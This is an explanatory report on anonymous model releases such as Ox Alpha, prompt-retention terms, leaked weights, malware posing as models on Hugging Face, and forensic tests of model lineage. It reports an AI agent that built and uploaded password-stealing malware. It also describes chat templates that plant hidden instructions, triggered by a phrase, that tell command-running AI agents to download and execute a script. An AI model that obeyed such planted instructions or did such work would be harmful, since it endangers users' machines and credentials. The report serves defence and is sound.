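Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter and OpenCode on 20 August. It was free, accepted text, images and video, and had a context window of about a million tokens. OpenCode advertised near-unlimited use for a week and capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day.

Ox Alpha processed about 23 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in six days, roughly 2.3 times the volume of the next-largest launch there, according to News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026). Z.ai later charged $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens for the model. At those prices, the free OpenRouter traffic alone would have cost users between $1.7 million and $5.8 million before any discounts, depending on the mix of input and output tokens. Z.ai's own costs may have been lower, but they were still more than an amateur could have paid.

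Some early praise needs discounting. Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, called the model "very impressive", but Stripe had agreed to buy OpenRouter the day before Ox Alpha appeared. The developer Ben Davis ran ten tasks from a software engineering benchmark and scored the model above 80%, against 65% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but warned that ten tasks were too few to rely on. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that on the full set he found it about level with a mid-strength setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

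People named at least five companies as the possible maker of Ox Alpha. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes Z.ai as the leading theory and Microsoft as a rival one, and says confidence in all the theories had fallen by the weekend. Technical traces pointed to Z.ai, and on 26 August the company confirmed to Bloomberg that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash and published the weights on Hugging Face.

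The published details allow a rough check on the economic argument. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters but uses only 18 billion for each token, and Z.ai trained it on 30 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 18 billion × 30 trillion, or 3.2 × 10²⁴, operations. The same formula gives nearly the same total for DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek priced its final run at $5.6 million. The calculation ignores differences in chips and the extra work of handling images and video, but it suggests a maker with several million dollars to spend on one training run.

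### Three accounts of the same prompts

While the maker was unknown, users had three different statements about what would happen to their prompts:

- The model's own listing, OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha*, stated that the provider retained prompts and answers but did not use them for training.
- OpenRouter's general terms for anonymous previews covered training, evaluation and improvement.
- OpenCode advertised zero retention by a provider it did not name.

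OpenCode's promise need not contradict the listing, because a company can keep data that arrives by one route and delete data that arrives by the other. The listing and the general terms are harder to reconcile, because both applied to OpenRouter users. The version of the terms dated 14 September, after the test had ended, gives priority to the listing and allows a provider to train on prompts only if that model's listing discloses the training.

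Under the same terms, access is free "in consideration for the provision of your User Content", so users provide their prompts in exchange for access. The terms also give OpenRouter a permanent and irrevocable licence to use that content to run and improve its service. OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a code before passing prompts on, and promises to forbid providers by contract from identifying users, but a name or password inside a prompt still reaches the provider. The terms ban health and financial information, which would rule out much ordinary office work.

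Researchers can sometimes catch a provider that breaks such terms. Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos planted unique web links and login details in about two million prompts sent to AI hosting companies. Each link or login appeared in only one prompt, so anyone using it meant that somebody had read that prompt. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that people used them, even when the sender had requested zero retention. OpenRouter removed three providers. The experiment did not test stealth models, but it is a good reason to put very little trust in a retention promise from an unnamed company.

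The disclosure came too late for users who had already sent confidential code. The owner's identity would have mattered a lot to some American companies, because in January 2025 the US government had placed Zhipu on its Entity List, a register of companies subject to export restrictions.

### Why companies leave their names off

Hiding the brand to get fairer judgements makes particular sense for HappyHorse, which competed in blind comparisons, and for Xiaomi, a phone maker that few programmers would expect to produce a leading coding model.

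Anonymity also attracts attention. GeekPark argues that many Chinese laboratories are "heard of but not used" abroad, and that a developer who would ignore another launch from one of them may click on a free model with a strange name. Developers then test it, argue about who made it and publicise it without payment. Z.ai's shares closed more than 12% higher the day after it claimed Ox Alpha as its own, although the release of the weights probably contributed.

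Hindustan Times suggests that companies also want more freedom to experiment. They get large amounts of realistic work to study, which can show where the model fails even if they don't train on it.

All of these motives eventually lead a company to claim a model that does well, and a company that expects to claim its model within days has its reputation at stake during the test. If someone found a backdoor in Ox Alpha's answers in September, Z.ai's reputation would suffer even though the model didn't carry its name in August. An intelligence service that never intends to claim its model doesn't face this risk.

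### When someone else posts the weights

The person who uploads a model's weights may have had no part in making them. The best-known case is the leak of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week after the announcement, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the weights. The leaker had paid for none of the training, which took Meta roughly a million GPU-hours for the largest model.

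Everyone knew that Meta had made LLaMA, but it was unclear whether the leaked files were Meta's originals. Researchers with approved copies could settle this by comparing the two sets of files byte for byte.

The second leak was harder to check. In late January 2024, an unknown account uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model named "miqu" to Hugging Face with almost no explanation. Users noticed that it performed much like Mistral's private models and used Mistral's prompt format. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model. The files were a compressed copy of that model, which Mistral had built by further training Meta's Llama 2.

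The account that published miqu belonged to neither of the companies that had paid for it. A downloader using the economic argument would have correctly concluded that the model had a well-funded maker, but the argument could not have helped them judge the stranger who handled the files last. Mensch's statement was good evidence of where the model came from, but it did not show that the uploaded files were free of tampering, and the public had no original to compare them with.

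Other supposed leaks contain no working model. In autumn 2026, someone described the Hugging Face repository burner22/numbat as an unfinished version of Anthropic's next Mythos model. Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới* reports that it was a fake. Its contents could be regenerated from the file names, so they were probably random numbers.

### What the known cases leave out

The economic argument fits at least eight of the nine stealth models with known makers. Those eight came from Z.ai (twice), Xiaomi, Alibaba, Ant Group, Meituan, MiniMax and StepFun, all of which had the money to develop a large model. The possible exception is Union Alpha, made by Unbiased. A website of unclear ownership, also named Union Alpha, describes it as a program that sends each prompt to several language models at once and combines their answers. If that is accurate, Unbiased could have offered a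 strong product without training a large model.

This success is less impressive than it looks, because the platforms had already excluded most poor makers. Anyone offering a large model to thousands of people for free has to pay for the computers that run it, and a provider on OpenRouter also has to deal with OpenRouter. A hobbyist who relabels somebody else's model can upload the file to Hugging Face at almost no cost, so we can learn little about such hobbyists from the 2026 cases.

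Coverage of the nine models reports no sabotage, which is mildly reassuring. But users were mostly testing whether the models could write code, so they could have missed a hidden backdoor. Nine is also a small number. Even if all nine were clean and were a random sample of anonymous models, the true rate of sabotage could be as high as 28%, because at that rate nine randomly chosen models would still all be clean about one time in twenty.

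These cases are not a random sample of anonymous models, because a model gets into the record only if its maker comes forward or somebody identifies it. Statisticians call this a selection effect. Companies usually come forward when a test goes well. Thieves and covert sponsors have good reason to stay hidden, and they may also work harder to remove technical traces.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 100 anonymous models appear in a year, of which 60 are company tests, 30 are relabelled copies and 10 have covert sponsors. Outsiders eventually learn who was behind 80% of the company tests, 20% of the copies and 10% of the covertly sponsored models.

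| Explanation | All anonymous models | Models with a known maker | Share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company test | 60 | 48 | 87% |
| Relabelled copy | 30 | 6 | 11% |
| Covert sponsor | 10 | 1 | 2% |

Someone who looked only at the known cases would estimate the share of covert sponsors at 2% when the true figure was 10%. If covert sponsors were never caught, the known cases would include none, however many there were.

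The same problem affects the time until disclosure, because a company that quietly drops a disappointing model never supplies a disclosure date. The share of secret company tests still unclaimed after six months could therefore be much higher than the 5% assumed earlier, even though Pony Alpha, Hunter Alpha and Ox Alpha all had confirmed owners within a week. If it is, six months without a claim is weaker evidence against a secret test than the earlier calculation assumed.

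The cases are useful if the reader considers where a model appeared. A free hosted model on OpenRouter with a large capacity and a silly name is by far most likely a company's test, and the immediate risk is to the user's prompts. For weights uploaded by a new account, miqu is a closer precedent than Ox Alpha, and the risk comes from whoever last had the chance to change the files.

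## Impersonated models and malicious files on model hubs

The stranger who leaked miqu uploaded a working model, but several of the malicious repositories that security researchers found on Hugging Face in 2026 contained no model. They used names that people were searching for and contained a program that stole from users. Training costs can't help someone judge such a repository, because its publisher didn't train a model.

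### A copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its address on Hugging Face is openai/privacy-filter. By 7 May, a fake version at Open-OSS/privacy-filter had reached first place on the site's trending list. The AI security company HiddenLayer describes the fake in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

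The fake's model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's genuine documentation. The one important difference was an instruction to run a program that came with the repository. On Windows, running it led to a second program that collected saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed without any visible sign. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the program on Windows to treat the machine as fully compromised and replace every password stored on it.

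The card contained a lot of accurate information about OpenAI's model, but a card takes seconds to copy, so its accuracy is hardly any evidence of who published it. The account name was a better clue, but not an obvious one, since OpenAI had already released open models under the name gpt-oss. PoisonGPT's account misspelt a real organisation's name, whereas "Open-OSS" contains no misspelling for a careful reader to catch.

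The repository gathered about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", and its evidence about the likes is strong. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and 10 fitted neither pattern.

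HiddenLayer gives no separate evidence about the downloads. The count averages nearly four downloads a second over 18 hours, and anyone willing to create hundreds of fake accounts could also write a script to download the same files repeatedly. The figure is probably inflated too, but nobody has shown by how much. Some real people must have seen the repository ranked first and downloaded it.

Infosecurity Magazine repeated HiddenLayer's warning about the numbers, but Fadilpašić wrote in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the malware had gone out to more than 240,000 computers. That would be true only if every download had gone to a different computer. Even then, many of those computers might have been Macs, or their owners might never have run the program.

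The fake likes also led investigators to another publisher, anthfu, which some of the suspicious accounts followed. On 24 April, anthfu had uploaded six repositories containing nearly the same malicious program, including one named DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

HiddenLayer also traced a web domain from the attack to other malware, which contacted a server known from an earlier campaign. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the earlier campaign delivered a program used only by Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group. HiddenLayer calls the campaigns "possibly linked" and thinks they are likely part of a broader operation against open-source software. These links are weak evidence of who made the fake Privacy Filter, because criminals can share or rent servers.

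### Addresses that change hands

Checking the account name letter by letter would have exposed the fake Privacy Filter, but it doesn't help if the name is correct and the account now belongs to someone else. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. Programs store these addresses and fetch the models automatically, often long after anyone last looked at the model's page.

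In September 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it named model namespace reuse. When an author deleted a Hugging Face account, anybody could register the account's name. The new owner could then create a model with the same name as the old one, and any program that still used the old model's address would fetch the new owner's files.

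An attacker can also impersonate a model that has moved to a new account. Suppose a small company named Larkspur publishes a translation model, and a larger company buys Larkspur and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects the old address to the new one, so a shop whose website uses larkspur/translate doesn't have to change anything. The buyer then deletes the Larkspur account. A year later, a stranger registers the name and creates a new model called "translate". The redirect stops working, and the next time the shop's website loads larkspur/translate, it gets the stranger's model without any error message.

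Unit 42 found abandoned addresses in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that rent out machines for running models. The team registered some of these names, uploaded its own models and got its code to run inside both services. It also found abandoned addresses in open-source projects. Google now checks its catalogue for models whose authors have disappeared.

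The reuse of account names is a problem for the idea of reputation as a bond. After an author closes an account, whoever registers the name next takes over a reputation that the author spent years building, and can cheat without losing anything of their own. Requesting an exact revision of a model protects the user, because the new owner's repository won't contain that revision and the download will fail. A signature would also help if the user's software checks it.

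An attacker can also register a real company's name before the company does. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), by a security tester who had used harmful models in authorised attacks, calls this "namespace squatting". The tester worried less about malicious files existing than about features of the site that lead people to run them, chiefly the way organisation accounts work. An engineer may trust any file in an account with their employer's name, while a file from an unknown user may go unopened among millions of others.

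### Counterfeit Qwen2 models

In October 2026, the security company Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. Most posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics cards.

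The most popular fake, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained a program that used the server to mine cryptocurrency, and no neural network. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control. The program ran only if the user had switched on trust_remote_code, the setting that lets a repository's own Python files run. Some legitimate models need this setting too, so a request to switch it on would not have looked strange.

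Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov's article came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but another account still offered a copy.

By 28 October, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny accounted for 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Pluto warned that this was not the number of infected servers, but it also found more direct evidence of harm. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably all in one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

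That income is a hundredth of the $500,000 assumed for an anonymous saboteur in the earlier table of invented figures. It would not have covered the $6,900 spent on computing for Puro-2B. The scheme could still make money because the attacker did not have to train a model.

Pluto believes the attacker speaks Chinese and was after money. It bases this on comments in the code, servers rented from Alibaba Cloud and the hours of activity. None of this identifies a person. Mining cryptocurrency for a few thousand dollars doesn't look much like the work of an intelligence service.

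### An AI agent as publisher

On 24 November, a newly created account published a model named "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", which looked like a fine-tune of one of Meta's small models. Its files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes what the software company JFrog found when it investigated.

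Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had created it and posted that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. From those secrets, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent named ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the repository. The agent was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and nobody has identified the person who directed it.

The account then published nine broken repositories to test how other software would react. Five hours after the first fake, it returned under a different name and published a second, "mistral-7b-utterance", which had no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

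The attack failed, but one agent made two fakes named after two well-known companies' models, renamed the account and ran a series of experiments, all within a day. That speed matters to anyone who relies on account names, because a publisher who loses an account can replace it with very little effort if an agent can do the work.

The agent exposed itself by testing the program on its own machine, and the Qwen2 attacker left backup files that gave researchers a starting point. As with the stealth models, the known cases are probably not typical, because careless attackers are easier to catch.

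### A search of the whole hub

Researchers can also search every repository for signs of a particular attack. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, searched all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face this way and found five malicious ones.

All five used GGUF, a file format popular with people who run compressed models on their own computers. Besides the weights, a GGUF file can contain a chat template, a short script that formats the conversation the way the model expects. The template can also add instructions that the user never sees. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* points out that most practitioners can see little of the instructions that templates add.

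According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), two of the five came from an account named Mir2k. Each file had a Windows program attached after the weights, where ordinary software never reads. The chat templates were clean until 26 November, when the publisher changed them to make the model start every answer with a command. If the user copied and ran the command, it started the hidden program, which could steal passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam.

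The other three, from an account named timdedid, targeted AI agents that have permission to run commands. When the user's message contained a common two-word phrase, the template inserted false instructions to download and run a script. This works like a backdoor with a trigger, but it sits in the template and needs no change to the weights. It is much easier to find than a backdoor in the weights because a person or a program can read the template's text.

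Loading any of the five models did no harm by itself. But a user who read the Mir2k template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it, and could then have downloaded the malicious version by updating the model two days later.

Switching to safetensors would solve only part of this problem. According to the company Spectrum Security, cited in HK01's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (2026), safetensors files don't allow extra data after the weights, but an attacker can still change the chat template, which comes in a separate file.

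### What the hub's scanners missed

Hugging Face runs several security scanners on uploaded files and shows the results to visitors. The scanners have missed many of the attacks that researchers later made public, although the researchers' reports leave out attacks that the scanners stopped.

In early 2024, JFrog found about 100 models on the hub that did something hidden and unwanted when loaded, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by l33tdawg (2024) as *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*. Hugging Face had detected none of them. Most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, and JFrog judged only 10 truly malicious. A count of "malicious models" can therefore vary tenfold depending on whether it includes the demonstrations.

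The security company ReversingLabs found two more malicious models in 2025. Both used deliberately damaged files in pickle, the old format that can run code during loading. Hugging Face's scanner stopped with an error at the damaged part and did not report the dangerous instructions before it. Help Net Security reported in *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) that, judging by screenshots, the models had been online for more than eight months. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a trial of a new attack method. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

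In March 2026, a fake Qwen2 model stayed up on Hugging Face for three days and was downloaded 108 times. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that each of the hub's scanners had either found "No issue" or not yet finished its check. The repository held a 10-kilobyte file where the weights should have been. Real weights for even a small language model take up hundreds of megabytes or more, so an attentive visitor would have seen from the file size that something was wrong.

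The scanners also missed the autumn attacks, for different reasons. Antipov explains that they missed the fakes Pluto found because they searched for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not recognise harmful behaviour in ordinary Python code. They also did not flag the second model from the ARTEX agent, which contained no pickle file for a pickle scanner to examine. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the five GGUF models.

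| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hub scanners | Known malware and dangerous instructions in pickle files | New Python code, chat templates, damaged files |
| Düzgün's scan | Hostile chat templates and data hidden after the weights | Harmful Python code, backdoors in the weights |
| Tracing one attacker (HiddenLayer, Pluto, JFrog) | Other repositories that share code, accounts or servers | Attackers who leave no common traces |

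None of these methods examines what the weights do, so a backdoor there would pass all three.

### Five in three million

The scan found five malicious repositories among 3,273,389, or about one in 655,000, but this is not the chance that a model is malicious. The scan counted only what its rules could recognise, and rules for chat templates and hidden data in GGUF files would have missed the fake Qwen2 models, which relied on Python code. Many of the repositories were also outside the scan's main target, GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number of GGUF repositories as 226,310, which makes the rate among those about one in 45,000.

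The scan also covered a single day, and most malicious repositories don't last long, so it would find fewer attacks than a year's record. If five are on the hub at any given moment and each stays up for a week, about 260 (5 ÷ 7 × 365) appear in a year. We don't know whether 26 November was a typical day.

A low rate also makes scanning harder. Suppose a scanner catches every malicious repository and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the clean ones. On Düzgün's numbers, it would report 5 real attacks and about 3,270 false alarms, so only about one warning in 650 would be correct. If a hub published all of these warnings, its users would learn to ignore them. This may be partly why scanners flag only patterns that are almost certainly bad and let unfamiliar ones through.

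Even so, a company can't dismiss the risk. If its 500 developers each download 20 models a year, the company makes 10,000 downloads. At a rate of one malicious download in 655,000, the chance that at least one of them is malicious is about 1.5% a year. If every malicious download led to a stolen set of keys, and each theft cost the company $5 million, the expected loss would be about $76,000 a year.

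The real figure could be much lower, because many malicious downloads do nothing, and developers who stick to well-known publishers avoid most of the danger. It could also be higher, because attackers copy whatever names people are searching for that week. The fake Privacy Filter was at the top of the trending list.

Düzgün's headline overstates the evidence by calling the 2,428 downloads of the five models "victims". The two Mir2k models account for 1,946 of those downloads, and anyone who downloaded either model before 26 November received the hidden program without the command that starts it. Others may never have run the command, or may have been using a Mac. The total had risen to 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed all five models on 29 November, according to HK01. Some of the late downloads may have come from researchers who had read the report.

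But a small number of real victims can suffer serious harm. A single decision to load a fake model on one cluster may account for all nine machines that Pluto saw mining. A thief who gets into a server that runs models for a whole company may also find the keys to the company's databases and cloud accounts.

### Names taken in advance

Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty. ThreatRoundup reports that they were named after models people expected companies to release soon. Anyone who searched for one of these models on its release day might have found Mir2k's page first.

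Someone who claims a model's name early may not be malicious. Two days after Z.ai's Ox Alpha appeared, when it was still anonymous and had no weights to download, someone created a Hugging Face page called *Ox Alpha — Quantized GGUF* for compressed copies that did not yet exist. The creator clearly labeled the page an unofficial placeholder and asked visitors to like it and follow an account on X for news.

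The author also warned people not to download files presented as Ox Alpha's weights unless they could verify the source. This was good advice, because nobody can make a compressed copy of a hosted model without the original weights, and Z.ai didn't publish those until 26 August. Any file offered as Ox Alpha before then had to be either leaked or not Ox Alpha. Another Hugging Face page using the name described a model with about 800 billion parameters, but the model Z.ai released has 320 billion.

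An empty placeholder page looks much the same whether its owner is honest or not. It can collect likes and followers before it contains any files, and the owner can add files later. Someone who visits after that sees a page that is already popular and older than the official release.

Attackers can stockpile accounts in the same way. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign, uncovered by JFrog in late 2026, that used 3,501 Hugging Face pages to lead visitors to password-stealing software. The attackers created all the pages on a single day from 175 accounts, most of which they had registered the year before. On the code-sharing site GitHub, their accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars, the site's equivalent of likes. An old account is a better sign than a new one only if people used what it published over those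 years.

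## Forensic tests: working out a model's origin from the model itself

Anyone can copy a model card, register a plausible account name or buy likes. The model itself is harder to disguise, because changing billions of weights enough to hide their origin can be expensive or damage the model. A lineage test looks for signs that someone made one model from another. Testers who have both models' weights can compare them directly, or compare what happens inside each model as it processes the same text. If a model is available only as a hosted service, they have to work from its answers.

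### Comparing the weights

Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights, even if they share a design. A fine-tune starts from its parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly. *HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) observed that once the original training has converged, further training barely changes the direction of the weights.

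To compare the directions of two models' weights, we write each model's weights as one long vector and calculate the cosine similarity. We multiply the matching entries, add up the products and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. A result of 1 means the same direction, and unrelated models score close to 0. Suppose a model has only two weights, 3 and −4, and a fine-tune changes them to 3.1 and −3.9. The similarity is (9.3 + 15.6) ÷ (5 × 4.982), or about 0.9996.

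A thief can defeat this simple score, known as PCS, by reordering the weights. Reordering the units within a layer doesn't change the model's answers, provided the next layer's weights are rearranged to match. If the thief swaps the two weights to −4 and 3, the score drops to −0.96. HuRef's other score, ICS, multiplies certain grids of weights together in a way that cancels the reordering. If *P* is the reordering and *A* and *B* are two of the grids, then (*AP*)(*BP*)ᵀ = *APP*ᵀ*B*ᵀ = *AB*ᵀ.

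### Comparing what happens inside

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares models' internal activity instead of their weights. The tester runs the same 200 texts through both models and records the numbers one layer outputs, usually the 18th. For each model, the tester then makes a table of how similar that layer's outputs are for every pair of texts. A formula called CKA compares the two tables and gives a score from 0 to 1. The layers can differ in size, and reordering their units doesn't change the score.

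Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on models that other people had made by further training Llama-2-7b, a model from Meta.

| Model made from Llama-2-7b | Further training, in tokens | PCS | ICS | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.025 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.013 | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 0.011 | 0.255 | 0.995 |
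| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.010 | 0.226 | 0.996 |

The PCS score for WizardMath is odd because ICS hardly changed. PCS may have failed there for a technical reason, such as a mismatch in how the files store the weights. REEF also recognised versions of Llama-2-7b with up to 90% of the parameters removed. When the team trained a copy to evade REEF, the copy became unusable as a language model.

Those results make REEF look clearly better, but a good test also has to avoid matching unrelated models. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models from seven families, counting a score of 0.5 or more as a match. PCS couldn't process one type of compressed model, so its figures come from fewer pairs.

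| Method | What it compares | Average score, related pairs | Average score, unrelated pairs | Related pairs caught | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Direction of the weights | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Products of weights that ignore order | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Internal activity at one layer | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Internal responses to chosen concepts | 0.898 | 0.692 | 100% | 2.1% |
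| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between paired prompts | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | How much each layer changes its input | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

At that cut-off, REEF wrongly flagged every unrelated model as derived. Part of the reason is a flaw in the usual CKA formula, which gives inflated scores when there are few texts and many numbers per text. Tang and colleagues applied it to two sets of random noise, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers, and got 0.976. A corrected formula gave 0.001.

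The correction didn't fix REEF, however. Seven separately trained models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. When the researchers replaced the weights with random numbers, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training seems to make models more alike, probably because they learn from similar text. Zhang and colleagues had found an average of only 0.24 between Llama-2-7b and unrelated models, but they used older models, which may explain some of the difference.

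REEF is more useful for shortlisting a model's possible parents than for establishing its origin. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduced it on 34 models and ranked the possible parents of each suspect by score. The true parent came first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21.

ICS has the opposite problem, and a lower cut-off might fix much of it. Llemma's score of 0.226 counts as a miss at the 0.5 cut-off, but unrelated pairs in Tang and colleagues' test averaged 0.003, so a score of 0.226 should still make a tester suspicious.

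Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, made no mistakes. For each layer, it measures how large a change the layer makes relative to its input, how that ratio differs from the previous layer's, and how far the result has moved from the starting point. If the input has length 10 and the layer adds a change of length 2, the ratio is 0.2. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) also reports perfect scores for a newer comparison of weights, on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. The comparison takes under 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The inventors of each method tested it themselves, on small samples. A method that wrongly flags about 3% of unrelated pairs as related could still get all 90 right.

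Some traces may predate the finished base model. *SeedPrints* (Tong et al.) reports that the random numbers a model starts training with leave a mark that lasts through large-scale training and later changes. A test for this mark could in principle distinguish two models that one company trained on the same data from different starting points.

### Comparing the answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena designed a test that needs only a model's answers (*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, 2025). They give several models the beginning of a sentence, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and record the next token each one produces. They avoid beginnings with an obvious continuation, since any competent model would complete those the same way.

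The share of prompts on which two models agree means little by itself. Among the small models in the study, separately trained pairs agreed 33% of the time on average, but two sizes of OpenAI's old GPT-2 agreed 64% of the time, although neither was made from the other. The test therefore compares the candidate parent with control models, which are similar models that could not be the parent. It reports a match only if the model being tested agrees with one candidate parent significantly more often than with all the other models.

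The researchers tried this on two collections from Hugging Face. The first had 100 fine-tunes of ten models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The second had 383 derived models and 148 that appeared to be independent, all under a billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the true parents.

Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels used to check the test. In the second collection, the researchers sometimes had to infer a model's parent from its name or from similar weights because the publisher hadn't stated it. The first collection has a different limitation. Every fine-tune in it had a parent on the list, so a wrong answer usually meant naming the wrong parent. A downloader also needs to know how often the test wrongly assigns a parent to an original model.

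The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the matches in the second collection were correct. A medical model will resemble other medical models because they use the same vocabulary, so comparing it only with general chatbots makes an ordinary resemblance look like copying. A control that comes from the same parent as the suspect hides a real match.

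The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to fool them. A company that knew about the test could alter some of its model's answers, a problem the researchers left for later work. They did not test models as large as the ones that cost millions of dollars to train.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, uses single-token answers to check whether a reseller is serving the model it advertises. He cites audits in which a substantial fraction of commercial services departed from the original weights. For anyone renting a model, such substitution may be a more immediate worry than who trained it.

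### A worked example

Suppose a company says that it trained its 3-billion-parameter model from scratch. We collect 20 public models that could be its parent and give the same 1,000 prompts to all 21 models. The company's model gives answers that match model A's on 54% of the prompts, model B's on 48% and each of the others' on 41% or less. We want to know whether A's lead over B could be due to chance.

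A standard test divides the lead by the amount of random variation we would expect. The average of the two rates is 0.51, so

*z* = (0.54 − 0.48) ÷ √(2 × 0.51 × 0.49 ÷ 1,000) = 2.68.

If the suspect agreed with A and B equally often, a lead this large for A would occur about 0.36% of the time. We picked A because it was ahead, so doubling that figure is fairer, but the resulting 0.7% is still well below the usual 5% limit.

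Testing many candidates also raises the chance of a false alarm. If we ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction divides the 5% limit by 20, giving 0.25%, so our result of 0.36% would no longer pass.

Nikolić and colleagues use a less wasteful procedure. They find the closest model first and then compare it once with each of the other 19. They sort the 19 results from least to most likely to be luck and apply a looser limit to each one in turn: 5% ÷ 19 for the first, 5% ÷ 18 for the second, and so on up to 5% for the last. The last comparison is with B, and its 0.36% is well below the 5% limit. For the next-closest model, luck would produce such a gap about three times in a billion, so all the other comparisons pass easily too. We conclude that the suspect is unusually close to A.

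With only 300 prompts and the same percentages, luck would produce a lead this large over B about 7% of the time, so we couldn't conclude anything. With 10,000 prompts, a lead of just 1.2 percentage points would pass the test. Two models unrelated to the suspect could easily differ by that much because one was trained on more of the same websites as the suspect. This is why the researchers' matches became slightly less reliable as they added prompts, even though they found more of the true parents.

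### Tokenizers and the identification of Ox Alpha

People who investigated the stealth releases of 2026 mostly used a cruder method, comparing token counts. A hosted service usually reports how many tokens a prompt contains, because it charges by the token. Laboratories split text into tokens differently, so a long chemical name might be seven tokens for one company's models and nine for another's. An investigator can send a set of awkward strings to the unknown model and compare its token counts with those from public tokenizers.

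davedean (2026), in *Identifying Pony Alpha*, used this method on the first of the year's stealth models and explained that it identifies a family of tokenizers, not a particular model. Companies tend to keep the same tokenizer for years. That makes it a helpful clue to the maker, but it can't tell one generation of the maker's models from the next.

For Ox Alpha, a developer known as unclecode built modelprint, a tool that sends nine probes to a service and compares the responses with those of known models. SiliconANGLE reported on 23 August, three days before Z.ai came forward, that Ox Alpha matched Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on six of the nine. The six included all four token counts, adjusted for the fixed text that a service adds to each prompt. No other laboratory's best candidate matched more than two of the four token counts.

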